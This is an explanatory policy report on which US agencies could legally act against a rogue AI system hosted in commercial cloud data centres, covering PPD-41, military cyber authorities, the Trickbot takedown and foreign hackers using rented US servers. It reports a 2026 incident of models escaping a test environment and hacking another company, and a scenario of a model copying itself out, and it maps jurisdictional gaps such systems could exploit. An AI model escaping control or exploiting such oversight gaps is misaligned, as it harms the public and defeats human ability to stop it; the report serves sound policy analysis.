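# When US national-security agencies would act against a rogue AI system hosted in the cloud

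## The agencies that could act and where their powers stop

A rogue AI system pursues goals or takes harmful actions that its developer and operator did not intend, and they have failed to stop it. Most powerful AI models run in large data centres, many of which belong to companies that rent out computing power to customers around the world. A rogue system that started breaking into other people's computers would therefore probably do so from a rented machine in a commercial building. No US agency is specifically responsible for dealing with such an attack. The United States has a federal police force that investigates computer intrusions, a civilian agency that helps victims defend themselves, a foreign intelligence service and a military command for operations in cyberspace. Each has its own legal powers, and in a serious incident they work together under a 2016 presidential directive.

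A system is rogue only while it acts without human direction and its operator has not stopped it. If a thief orders a model to break into a bank and it does, the model is a tool and the thief is the attacker, even though the model caused harm. On 21 July 2026 the AI developer OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and hacked into another company, with no human directing them. In *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS called this the first publicly known incident of its kind and noted that people had detected the attack and cleaned up after it. Those models therefore fitted the definition only temporarily.

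Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what it does. A contributor to the policy journal Just Security explained that it can result from misalignment (the model's goals differ from the ones its makers wanted), an adversary taking over the system, or failures among several AI systems working together. Gruetzemacher's (2026) framework for responding to loss of control addresses severe cases, in which systems operate outside anyone's control.

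A rogue AI system and a hacking tool used by a person can look identical to an investigator, because both appear as commands arriving from a cloud company's address. Much of the law depends on who sent the commands and which country the machine is in. This makes attribution important, which means establishing who or what is behind an attack with enough confidence to act on it.

### Who can switch the machine off

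A cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google owns or leases data centers and runs the physical servers in them. Software on each server divides it into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and the provider rents these out by the hour or second. A customer opens an account, adds a payment method and receives digital keys for starting and stopping machines. The customer decides what runs inside a virtual machine, but the provider controls everything underneath. It can cut the machine's network connection, freeze it, delete it or close the whole account without cooperation from whatever is running inside.

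An AI developer's power to stop a model depends on who controls the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, often rented ones, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can then cut off one customer or withdraw the model from everybody. Other developers publish their weights, so a customer can copy the file onto a rented machine and run the model there, where the developer cannot shut it off. AI agents are models connected to tools so that they can carry out long tasks by themselves. Often an agent's model runs on servers the developer controls, while the software that executes its commands runs in a customer's cloud account. Either the developer or the cloud provider can then stop the agent.

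In most cases, a company can act well before any official can. Its engineers already run the machines, the large providers' standard contracts let them suspend an account that endangers others, and they don't need a judge's approval. The companies also know more about advanced AI. CNAS (2025) found that this expertise is concentrated in a handful of firms and that the government is still catching up. A commentary from CEPA, a think tank on European and transatlantic policy, proposes that governments formalize the companies' early role by setting thresholds in advance. Within those thresholds, providers could take narrow, reversible steps such as revoking access or suspending a program. Public authorities would take the lead once containment needed more than that.

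But someone at the company has to notice the problem and be willing to act against a paying customer or the company's own product. The switch also works only on machines the company controls. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) illustrates that weakness with a scenario in which a developer's safety team fears that the company's newest model could soon hack its way out of the company's research space and copy itself to a remote data centre. Some employees in the scenario foresee the danger but do not know which official to call.

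The cloud provider may not know who its customer is. The 2023 national cyber strategy proposed that cloud companies verify their customers' identities, but the 2026 strategy drops the idea, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted. The federal government may also never learn of an incident. According to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis of the July intrusion by the policy institute IAPS, no federal rule requires developers to report on the models they use internally or on incidents involving them.

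### Crime, war and espionage

If the companies can't or won't stop a system, the government needs a legal basis for intervening. The United States Code groups federal statutes by numbered title, and officials use three of the titles as shorthand for kinds of power: Title 18 for criminal law, Title 10 for the armed forces, and Title 50 for national defence and intelligence.

The main computer-crime statute in Title 18 is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), it covers people who intentionally enter a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information, who do so with intent to defraud, or who knowingly send code that intentionally causes damage. These offences all depend on a person's state of mind, and in a true rogue case no person meant the intrusion to happen. Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2026), found no cases on criminal liability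 for autonomous hacking by AI agents as of July 2026. It also warned that people can't necessarily escape liability by deliberately avoiding learning what their systems are doing. The gap probably matters more at trial than on the first day of an emergency, because the FBI can investigate an intrusion long before anyone knows whom to charge, or whether to charge anyone.

Title 10 is the basis for military operations, including in cyberspace. Title 50 contains the rules for intelligence work and for covert action, meaning an operation to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president must approve each covert action in writing and inform Congress. Accessing a server can fall under any of three titles. Entering a foreign server to read its files is intelligence collection, while entering it on military orders to wipe it is a military operation. Copying files from a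 server in Virginia with a warrant is law enforcement under Title 18.

US military and intelligence agencies have powers to act mainly against targets abroad, but a foreign attacker can rent a machine in Virginia as easily as one in Frankfurt. The government kept the domestic limit even in a recent order that allows aggressive action. *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a White House memorandum from August, lets vetted private companies break into and disrupt the computers of foreign criminal groups under the supervision of the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. A company that finds it has unintentionally targeted an American, or any information system located in the United States, must stop the operation and report it. The two officials who run the programme cannot approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone.

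The memorandum covers foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime and are not part of a government. A gang that loses control of its own AI agent might still qualify, but a model acting on no one's behalf is not obviously a "group".

### What each agency may do

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, is the lead federal agency for investigating cyber intrusions, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, published in mid-2026 by Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government. FBI agents can question the account holder, ask a provider to preserve records, and obtain warrants to search an account or seize equipment. With a court's approval, they have also remotely removed malicious software from infected computers. But they have no general power to order a company to turn off a model on their own authority.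 They also generally need a warrant for the contents of an account, unless the provider volunteers them in an emergency that threatens life. The FBI's quickest option is probably to phone the provider. A provider that learns its server is attacking a hospital has good reason to shut it down without waiting for a legal order.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, helps victims of cyberattacks. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies about their own systems, and it offers warnings, advice and technical help to everyone else, including cloud companies and water utilities. It cannot order a private company to shut down an AI model. After the July intrusion, the broadcaster DW reported that two members of Congress, Lieu and Moran, want to give Homeland Security that authority. According to Horizon, by mid-2026 CISA had lost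 about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign intelligence from communications and computers, under surveillance law that restricts what it may gather about Americans and inside the country. It also protects national-security systems, meaning the government's classified and military networks. For these systems, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), from June, lets the NSA's director issue an emergency directive on reasonable suspicion of a substantial threat. The directive can order the head of an agency to take any lawful action with respect to that agency's system. This power extends to systems that a contractor runs for the agency, including those in a commercial cloud. It would not let the director order action against a rogue model running on the same provider's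 ordinary commercial servers.

The NSA may know better than any other agency what a given model can do, but that knowledge gives it no authority to stop a model inside the United States. Horizon noted that, under an executive order of June 2026, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their hacking ability.

US Cyber Command conducts military operations in cyberspace. It can disable an adversary's servers abroad when it has orders to, under approval rules in a classified presidential memorandum known as NSPM-13. It has no general authority to police American networks. General Joshua Rudd heads both Cyber Command and the NSA, an arrangement known as the "dual hat". He may therefore learn through the NSA where a hostile server is and command the forces able to disable it, but the two agencies' powers are separate. Being able to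 read the server does not give NSA staff the authority to wipe it, and Cyber Command's operators need military orders before they do so.

Capacity also limits what the Pentagon can do. Katie Sutton, its cyber policy chief, said in September 2026 that the department now receives far more requests for cyber operations than its forces can fulfil (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*).

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. CAISI can tell the rest of the government what a model can do, but it has no power to compel anyone. Another Commerce bureau administers export controls, which the department used in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to one AI model.

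CAISI is also in the early stages of working out how to respond when AI systems cause harm. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation to a government workshop in May, separated attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. A rogue system falls under malfunction. Raunak and Cihon planned to update existing cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI. They were also planning recommendations for misuse and malfunction, but were still asking the workshop what works and what doesn't.

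The National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security decisions, sits above the agencies. It settles disputes between departments and brings the president options, but it has no hackers and makes no arrests. Those options may include emergency powers over the economy and communications that no agency can invoke alone. The NSC's influence varies with the people around the president. Horizon cited reporting that the NSC's cyber staff was not central to drafting the June executive order, which gives the council no role. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a separate White House office, reportedly did much of the writing.

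### When the military may act at home

The NSA and Cyber Command are part of the Department of Defense, so using them against a machine in Virginia raises a question under the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878. The act makes it a crime to use the armed forces it names to execute the laws, unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly authorised it. The Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* gives the penalty as a fine or up to two years in prison. Department regulations go further and bar all the services, including their civilian staff, from direct law enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*.

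The act restricts law enforcement, which is only part of what soldiers might do on American soil. Disabling a rented server looks very much like law enforcement if the purpose is to gather evidence against the account holder. If the purpose is to stop a foreign attack in progress, government lawyers could call it national defence. Neither description fits well when an AI system has no human behind it, and it is unclear how the act would apply.

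The military has established ways to help without taking over, and the Air University's *Air Force Cyber Law Primer* covers the main ones. The Stafford Act, the general disaster-relief law, applies to both human-caused and natural incidents. The Economy Act lets one federal agency pay another for services, so the FBI could borrow military specialists. "Immediate response authority" lets a commander answer a local request for help when lives are at stake and there is no time to ask Washington. The Pentagon issued an interim policy for computer incidents in June 2017, after GAO, Congress's audit office, had recommended that it clarify who does what. Civilians stay in charge under all of these. The military can supply equipment, people to operate it, training and advice, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* described.

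Governors can act on their own through the National Guard. The Congressional Research Service (2020) explained that Guard units answer to their state's governor until the president calls them into federal service, and that the Posse Comitatus Act covers them only after that. A governor could send a Guard cyber team to an affected utility the same day.

The act might not hold as firmly in a crisis as its wording suggests. *Justice Department Releases Opinion on Military Arrests Near Borders* (Beck, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that soldiers may make arrests in the immediate vicinity of "national defense areas" for alleged crimes there. The opinion followed an order about land on the Mexican border and doesn't concern computers, but it is some evidence that this administration reads the act narrowly.

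### The 2016 directive on cyber incidents

President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) in July 2016 to settle who leads the response to a serious cyber incident in the United States. The directive, published as *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently jeopardises computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. The definition doesn't require a human attacker, so it easily covers an incident caused by an AI system that nobody is controlling. The directive's opening lines also list malfunction among the dangers, alongside malicious activity, human error and acts of nature.

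Agencies pursue three lines of work at the same time. The Justice Department, through the FBI, leads "threat response", which means investigating the attack, attributing it and finding ways to disrupt it. Homeland Security, through an operations centre now part of CISA, leads "asset response", which means helping victims protect and repair their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. Whichever agency hears of an incident first must quickly notify the others, so if a victim calls the FBI, CISA should hear about it too.

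A significant cyber incident is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties or public health and safety. The government grades incidents on a scale from 0 to 5, and those at level 3 or above count as significant.

| Level | Name | What officials judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | The event is unconfirmed or of no consequence |
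| 1 | Low | Harm to the interests listed above is unlikely |
| 2 | Medium | Harm is possible |
| 3 | High | Demonstrable harm is likely |
| 4 | Severe | Significant harm is likely |
| 5 | Emergency | There is an imminent threat to infrastructure services on a wide scale, to the stability of the national government or to American lives |

Officials can declare an incident significant before anyone has been hurt, because the test is whether harm is likely. But the scale measures only consequences, so a model that has escaped all human control and has so far only sent spam would rank near the bottom.

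At level 3 and above, the agencies can set up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a joint team that may include companies. In a rogue AI case, these would presumably be the cloud provider and the developer. NSC committees can order a group to be formed, and two or more of the agencies that regularly take part can also trigger one by requesting it. One must be formed if the victim is on Homeland Security's list of infrastructure operators whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the nation. Each agency in the group keeps command of its own people, and an explicit clause leaves its legal authority unchanged.

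PPD-41 probably still governs in December 2026. A presidential directive outlasts the president who signs it unless a successor replaces it, and no public document appears to have replaced this one, though a classified revision is possible. DiMolfetta, in *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, cited four people familiar with White House plans to re-examine PPD-41, NSPM-13 and the rules on protecting critical infrastructure. The administration's cybersecurity strategy, released in March 2026, left specific directives to a later plan, according to Axios in *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026). June's memorandum on national-security systems revoked two older orders by name but did not mention PPD-41, and under its general provisions it does not implicitly alter existing presidential directives. CISA's draft update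 of the national response plan, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), is based on PPD-41 and had closed for comment by August 2025.

The people and offices responsible for cyber incident response have changed more than the written policy. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) made the president's cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, chair of the group that guides policy during an incident. The first Trump administration abolished that post in 2018, and Congress later created the National Cyber Director outside the NSC. With CISA's staff also down by a third, agencies could easily begin their response to an emergency by arguing about who should convene the group.

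### A water utility under attack

An invented case will make these boundaries easier to compare. The March 2026 strategy singles out water utilities, among other infrastructure, for protection, according to the law firm Skadden's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026).

Suppose a model running from a paid cloud account breaks into the control system of a water utility in a mid-sized American city and starts changing how much chlorine goes into the water. The engineers notice, switch to manual control and report the intrusion. Their logs show that it came from a cloud provider's address, and the model keeps trying to get back in.

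- A software company in Ohio holds the account, on servers in the United States. It had set an agent to look for flaws in its own products, and its staff answer the phone but have so far failed to stop it.
- A foreign state rented the account, also on American servers, through a front company. The model may be doing exactly what its operators want, in which case it is a weapon and not a rogue system, but nobody at the utility can tell.
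- The servers stand in a data centre abroad and belong to a foreign provider.
- Nobody can find an owner. The name on the account is false, the payment card is stolen, and no person seems to be giving the model instructions.

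## Cyber Command's 2020 operation against the Trickbot botnet

In autumn 2020, US Cyber Command broke into the criminal network Trickbot and cut it off from many of the computers it had hijacked. The law professor Robert Chesney wrote in *Persistently Engaging TrickBot* (2020) that this was apparently the first publicly confirmed case of the command disrupting a non-state actor (a person or group that does not act for a government) outside an armed conflict. The operation is therefore the closest precedent for the versions of the water-utility attack in which no foreign state gives the orders.

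### What Trickbot was and why officials feared it

Trickbot was a botnet, a large set of hijacked computers that one operator controls remotely. Its software appeared in 2016 as a tool for emptying bank accounts, and the Russian-speaking criminal group that ran it kept adding features. By 2019 the group could use it to control an infected machine, steal passwords or install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Microsoft counted more than a million infected devices, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber Command, Microsoft take action against TrickBot botnet before Election Day*. Chesney put the number between one and three million.

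The group also rented out access to the botnet. It would talk only to new customers with a long record in the criminal underworld, but North Korean agents apparently gained access at least once and used the botnet to deliver their own malware. In September 2020, attackers apparently used Trickbot to plant ransomware at Universal Health Services, an American hospital company. The attack shut down computers and affected some 400 health-care institutions in the United States and Britain.

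Officials worried most about the presidential election on 3 November. Ransomware on voter-registration systems could cause confusion and delays at the polls even if it changed no votes. Homeland Security officials had discussed with Cyber Command the danger to state and local networks, and one of CyberScoop's anonymous sources said these officials also advised the command on when to strike.

Chesney knew of no public evidence that anyone planned to use Trickbot against the election, though the government may have had secret intelligence. As far as the public record shows, officials acted because the botnet had a dangerous capability and the election was approaching, and they did not wait for an attack to begin.

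### The operation, step by step

Infected machines received instructions from command servers, which they located using a configuration file. On 22 September, someone with access to Trickbot's control system used it to send out a false configuration file. The file gave the command server's address as 127.0.0.1, which on any computer means "this machine", so an infected computer that accepted the file would try to contact itself and receive no instructions. The intruder sent out another false file on 1 October.

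The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that the intruder also added millions of invented victims to Trickbot's database. To use the data properly, the operators would have had to separate the real victims from the invented ones.

Winterford reports in *Cyber Command and Microsoft pile in on TrickBot* that the operation surprised private analysts who were planning their own takedown. KrebsOnSecurity broke the news of the disruption on 2 October without knowing who was responsible. On 9 October the Washington Post attributed it to Cyber Command, citing four unnamed US officials. The command declined to comment.

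Meanwhile, on 6 October, Microsoft's lawyers told a federal court in Virginia that Trickbot's programs posed as parts of Windows and so infringed the company's copyright. The court allowed Microsoft and its partners to disable the addresses of Trickbot's command servers, block access to the content on those servers and stop the operators from renting more servers. Microsoft announced the operation on 12 October and said that it was separate from the government's.

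The order bound only companies in the United States. A source told Winterford that Microsoft would ask providers in about 20 other countries to help, though Russia and some other countries that hosted the servers probably wouldn't cooperate. Lumen, a large network operator that had helped map the servers, began discarding traffic addressed to them.

### How soon the botnet recovered

The disruption did not last long. Some infected machines never received the false file, and Trickbot had backup channels, including one through the anonymity network Tor. Alex Holden of Hold Security told KrebsOnSecurity that the operators were "running normally" by 10 October. The operators still had data stolen from more than 2.7 million systems. Holden also said some were talking about raising their ransom demands from around 10 per cent of a victim's annual revenue to 100 or 150 per cent.

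The officials who spoke to the Post had expected the botnet to recover and said they wanted to distract its operators for a while. Healey (2021), in *When Should U.S. Cyber Command Take Down Criminal Botnets?*, judged that they had succeeded. Trickbot started to resurface in November and seems to have spread further, but Healey thought the operation had suppressed it long enough to protect the election.

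The evidence for that is thin. More than three weeks before the vote, Holden said the gang's ransomware business was almost fully restored. Microsoft then acted against the same network, so the effects of the two operations are hard to separate. It is also unclear whether the gang ever intended to interfere with the election.

### Does the law require a foreign power?

Winterford noted at the time that nobody outside the government knew what legal authority Cyber Command had used. Several laws and one presidential memorandum could have supported the operation. Their use against a rogue AI system would depend largely on whether they require the adversary to be a foreign government or something like one.

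About six months before the Trickbot operation, Ney (2020), then the Defense Department's general counsel, described how Pentagon lawyers review cyber operations in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*. They start with Article II of the Constitution, which lets the president use the armed forces to defend the nation and serve important national interests. The executive branch holds that the president needs Congress's approval only for operations that amount to "war". Government lawyers judge that largely by the danger to American troops, which is very low for people working remotely from Maryland. Chesney, in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, concluded that most if not all cyber operations would fall below the threshold. This reasoning does not depend on the attacker being a state.

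Section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, is the main statute on the subject. Under it, the Secretary of Defense shall conduct such operations, "when appropriately authorized", to defend the United States and its allies, "including in response to" malicious activity by a foreign power. The definition of a foreign power, taken from surveillance law, covers governments and international terrorist groups, among others, but not an ordinary criminal gang.

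The original 2015 text covered only responses to a foreign power. Congress rewrote the section in 2018, and the word "including" made a foreign power's attack one example of what the military may defend against. The current text can cover Trickbot's operators, and probably an AI system that serves nobody. But the section doesn't authorise any particular operation, so approval has to come from the president or someone to whom the president has delegated that power.

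Cyber Command usually works in secret, and a secret operation abroad could count as covert action, which has stricter approval rules. The law exempts "traditional military activities", but officials argued for years over whether anything in cyberspace could qualify. In 2018 the members of Congress negotiating that year's defence bill complained that the dispute had limited the Pentagon to operations it could carry out openly.

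Congress settled the matter by adding a clause to section 394 that treats clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities. The president or the Secretary of Defense must authorise them. The clause lists the purposes they may serve, but Chesney suspected that the list had no real effect because one entry covers operations "as directed by the President or the Secretary". The exception doesn't require a foreign power to be involved, so it could cover an operation against an ownerless AI system. The Secretary must notify the armed services committees within 48 hours after a sensitive operation, so Congress may learn of it only once it is over.

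NSPM-13, the classified 2018 memorandum on approving cyber operations, sets the level at which a proposed operation must be approved. According to C4ISRNET's *New cyber authority could make all the difference in the world* (2018), it lets the president delegate authority for particular missions to the Secretary of Defense and has the Pentagon lead the consultation between agencies. The National Security Council led that consultation under the previous policy. MeriTalk's *Congress receives long awaited memorandum from White House on cyber policy* reports that Congress did not see the text for more than 17 months.

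In *The Pentagon's General Counsel on the Law of Military Operations in Cyberspace* (2020), Chesney pieced together what officials had revealed about the delegation. It covers operations that fall short of a use of force and would not cause death, destruction or significant economic harm. Ney had added that the operations are "time-sensitive". These descriptions cover an operation's effects and urgency, but not who its target must be.

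A 2019 law requires that when the Secretary of Defense approves a plan under delegated authority, the notice to Congress list the countries where the military may act. The Pentagon may therefore use the delegation to approve plans for specific countries. A plan written for one country might not help against a system running in another, and the decision might then go back to the president.

Section 1642 of the 2019 defence act is much narrower. It applies when the president or the defence secretary determines that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting "an active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the American government or people. Cyber Command may then take proportional action to disrupt the attacks, but only in foreign cyberspace. The Senate's first draft named only Russia, according to the negotiators' explanation in U.S. Congress' *John S. McCain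 National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018).

Section 1642 mentions attempts to influence elections, which fits what officials feared in 2020. To use it against Trickbot, however, someone would have had to determine that Russia was behind a campaign of attacks. The section plainly does not cover an AI system that serves nobody. That does not make an operation against such a system illegal, because the section expressly leaves the Secretary's other authority intact. Chesney read it as extra protection against constitutional objections rather than a list of the only permitted targets.

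Congress has since passed two more laws of this type. A 2022 provision lets the president order operations abroad against a campaign of attacks on critical infrastructure, but the attacker must be a foreign power. It would not cover an ownerless model's attack on a water utility, even though the utility is critical infrastructure. A 2023 provision covers Mexican criminal organisations engaged in trafficking and other illegal activity across the southern border. Congress is evidently willing to name non-state targets, but the ones it has named are organisations of people.

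If no foreign power were behind an attack, Cyber Command would lose its most explicit support from Congress, but the president could still rely on Article II and section 394. The location of the server is probably a bigger obstacle. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts the authorised work of law-enforcement and intelligence agencies but does not mention the military. Ney argued that it would be unreasonable to apply the act to military operations "abroad against foreign actors", and Chesney agreed. That argument supports an operation against a foreign gang's server in Frankfurt, but it is much weaker if the server is in Virginia or the target is a model with no nationality.

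Even the Trickbot operation came close to this limit. Many of the infected computers were in the United States, and the false configuration file presumably reached some of them.

### When should soldiers take down a criminal botnet?

Having the legal power to act doesn't settle whether the military should. In the national-security journal Lawfare, Healey, a Columbia University researcher who had worked on cyber policy in the White House, proposed five conditions for military operations against criminals. The White House would confirm that an operation met all five before the military acted.

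| Condition | What it requires | Trickbot in 2020, as Healey judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Imminence | A period of danger for national security is approaching, or intelligence suggests that someone will soon use the malware far more dangerously | Met: the election was weeks away |
| Severity | The malware is particularly large or dangerous, or is likely to cause both deaths and destruction of a military kind | Met: one security firm ranked it the fourth most common malware of 2020, affecting 8% of organisations |
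| Overseas focus | Most of the malware is outside the United States | Met: it had a concentration in the US but had spread worldwide |
| Adversary | The malware has ties to China, Russia, North Korea or Iran | Met: the criminals associated with it had often worked with Russian intelligence |
| Military as a "last-ish" resort | Nobody else is acting effectively, or the military can add something that others can't | Not met: Microsoft was already working on its own takedown |

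None of the four versions of the water-utility attack would clearly meet all the conditions. Poisoned drinking water would clearly be an imminent threat, and probably a severe enough one. But the Ohio company's agent runs on American servers and has no link to a hostile state. The foreign state's front company may have that link, but its servers are American too. The data centre abroad meets the overseas condition, but its location doesn't show who is behind the attack. If nobody can find an owner, nobody can show a tie to one of the four states either.

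Healey expected officials to bend the adversary condition first if a criminal threat looked severe enough, and advised them not to except in the most dire emergencies. The condition is meant to keep the military from becoming a police force. Officials would have more reason to bend it for a rogue AI system than for a gang, because there might be no one for the police to arrest. Healey's example of the Conficker malware is similar. Many observers feared that Conficker would turn destructive on 1 April 2009, and defenders still don't know who made it or why.

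Healey welcomed the Trickbot operation as a one-off but objected to making such operations routine. The internet now carries people's money, work and private lives, and giving the military wide powers over it in peacetime would break with the American tradition of civilian control. Healey would let companies do whatever they can alone, and let law enforcement do whatever it can without the military. If generals persuade Congress that only they can stop criminal hackers, Congress may fund the military instead of the Justice Department or Homeland Security. Cyber Command also apparently did not coordinate with Microsoft, which had more experience, so its operation may have been unnecessary or may even have harmed the company's effort.

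Chesney gave a more favourable account, based on the command's doctrine of "persistent engagement", which means contesting adversaries continually, including inside their own networks. Operators repairing a botnet spend time and money they could have spent on attacking new victims. The command had already used the same technique twice and might be able to keep using it, since each time the operators restored their own access, they could also restore the command's. The leak to the Post might also have been a warning to stay away from the election.

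This reply is a good one for a gang, though Holden reported that the operators discussed much larger ransoms, which suggests they were not very frightened. It is less convincing for a rogue AI system. A model that serves nobody may not respond to a warning, and repeated disruption would wear it down only if it had trouble replacing its accounts and computing power. Most of the benefit would have to come from shutting machines off directly, which worked against Trickbot for only days. An agent that depends on a single model server would be easier to stop, but the company running the server could do that without the military.

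### The August 2026 memorandum on private cyber operations

The August 2026 White House memorandum on private cyber operations offers a way to attack foreign criminals' computers without using Cyber Command. A company proposes an operation, and the programme's directors at Justice and Homeland Security must approve it in writing before the company acts. The company can also contract with other businesses that pass it information about threats they have seen. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its agreement with them.

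The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) describes the programme as a tool for federal law enforcement. The operations form part of law enforcement's "investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations", a phrase very close to the wording of the exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This has a legal advantage, because participating companies would work under that exemption, which the act gives to law enforcement but doesn't expressly give to the military.

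The target must be a "foreign group" that conducts cyber-enabled crime against the US government, a US person or US interests. The definition leaves out any group that belongs to a foreign state's own institutions or acts entirely on such a state's orders. Officials are to assume that neither exclusion applies unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise.

Trickbot's operators would easily fit this definition, since occasional work with Russian intelligence would not exclude them. Healey's test is nearly the opposite, as it says the military should act only if the criminals have ties to a hostile state. Healey wanted his test to keep soldiers out of ordinary policing, while the memorandum's definition is meant to keep private companies from attacking foreign governments.

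However, a company could not simply repeat Cyber Command's 2020 operation. Cyber Command sent the false configuration file to infected machines generally, so the memorandum's stop rule for computers in the United States would apply. An operation directed at Americans would first need any authorisation the law requires, possibly a judge's order. The two directors also cannot approve anything likely to amount to a use of force under international law.

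An AI system acting for nobody fits the definition badly:

- **"Group".** The memorandum does not define the word. In ordinary use it means people, and calling several copies of one model a group would stretch it.
- **"Foreign".** A model has no citizenship. Officials could look at where its server is, where its developer is based or who rented the account, and these may point to different countries.
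- **"Crime".** The guilty state of mind may be missing, as in any true rogue case.

The presumption about state ties does not fill these gaps, because it applies only after officials have decided that they are dealing with a foreign group. It doesn't let them assume that an unknown attacker is foreign or human. A foreign gang that has lost control of its AI agent is an easier case, because the gang's original decision to attack may well have been a crime.

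In practice, an ownerless system might still end up on a target list by mistake, because its intrusions would look like a gang's work and investigators could reasonably attribute them to an unidentified gang abroad. *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) argues that investigators need to establish whether someone ordered an AI system's harmful behaviour or it came from unexpected autonomous action, a malfunction or a hijacking. The memorandum calls for a procedure to ensure that operations hit only qualifying groups, but part of the guidance for that procedure is in a classified annex. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the think tank CSIS, found that the memorandum lacked details that would decide whether the programme succeeds.

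Mistaking a state for a criminal group could be more dangerous. Suppose the foreign state in the water-utility case had rented servers abroad instead of in the United States. Without clear intelligence about the front company, officials would treat it as an ordinary criminal group, and a private American firm could end up attacking a foreign government's operation.

The programme could also produce a rogue AI system. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out that nothing in the memorandum stops companies from using AI agents to carry out the attacks, and warns that an agent built for attacking could hit the wrong targets or provoke a military confrontation if its operators lost control of it. It recommends realistic testing beforehand, live monitoring, a narrower set of targets and a built-in way to shut the agent down. Without a way to shut it down, a company that discovered its agent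 inside an American computer might be unable to obey the order to stop.

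## Foreign hackers on rented American servers and what the NSA could not see

The limits on US military and intelligence agencies at home give foreign attackers a good reason to work from inside the United States. In 2020 and early 2021, Russian and Chinese government hackers did so by renting servers in American data centres. The Russian hackers spied on federal agencies in the campaign known as SolarWinds, and the Chinese hackers broke into organisations that ran Microsoft's Exchange email software. The NSA's director then told Congress that his agency lost sight of such attackers once they reached American networks. A rogue AI system on a rented machine in Virginia would be just as hard for the NSA to see, even if it had ended up there by chance.

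### How the intruders used American servers

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor their networks. Hackers believed to work for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into SolarWinds' systems by September 2019 and later added a back door, or secret way in, to Orion updates. About 16,000 customers downloaded the infected versions, according to Zero Day's *Research Uncovers New Command Servers Used in SolarWinds Campaign*. The back door waited about two weeks on each customer's system and then contacted a command server for instructions. The hackers picked about 100 of these victims and sent them more malware.

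All the command servers that handled this first contact were in the United States. Some of the servers that delivered the second round of malware were also there, but nearly all those for a third round were abroad. The hackers used different servers for each victim and registered them under different names over several years. They also bought web domains that real people or businesses had once owned, which made the domains look respectable.

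The security firm FireEye discovered the campaign after the hackers broke into its own network. FireEye reported that the hackers used virtual private servers (rented virtual machines) to connect mainly from addresses in the victim's country. An American company's security team is less likely to question traffic going to Virginia than traffic going to Russia.

Operating from American servers also hid the hackers from the government. They broke into nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Hacked From Inside U.S., 100+ Orgs Compromised*. Anne Neuberger, then the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber, said intelligence agencies mostly cannot see into private networks because the country has chosen privacy as well as security.

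Microsoft's *New nation-state cyberattacks* (2 March 2021) described a similar method. Hafnium, a state-sponsored group in China, operated mostly from leased servers in the United States. It got into a victim's Exchange server with a stolen password or a previously unknown flaw, then installed a web shell, a small program for controlling the server remotely. It sent commands and stole data through the leased servers.

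Microsoft released fixes the same day, but other hackers could study them to find the flaws. A senior official told a briefing that organisations had hours, not days, to install the fixes (White House, 2021). The National Security Council led the response and set up a Unified Coordination Group, the joint team that the 2016 directive provides for. It was the first such group to include private companies, although the directive had always allowed this. With a court's approval, the FBI later removed some of the intruders' back doors.

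### What Nakasone told Congress

General Paul Nakasone, who then headed both the NSA and Cyber Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 March 2021 that the trouble was that "we can't see all of the dots," rather than a failure to connect them (*To Receive Testimony on United States Special Operations Command*, 2021).

Nakasone said legal barriers and other disincentives kept companies from telling the government about intrusions, so officials struggled to learn the full extent of an attack. He also said the NSA and Cyber Command could watch an attacker abroad, but not after the attacker moved onto American networks. Foreign hackers knew this, he said, and could set up on an American provider's service, do their work and take everything down before the authorities could get a warrant.

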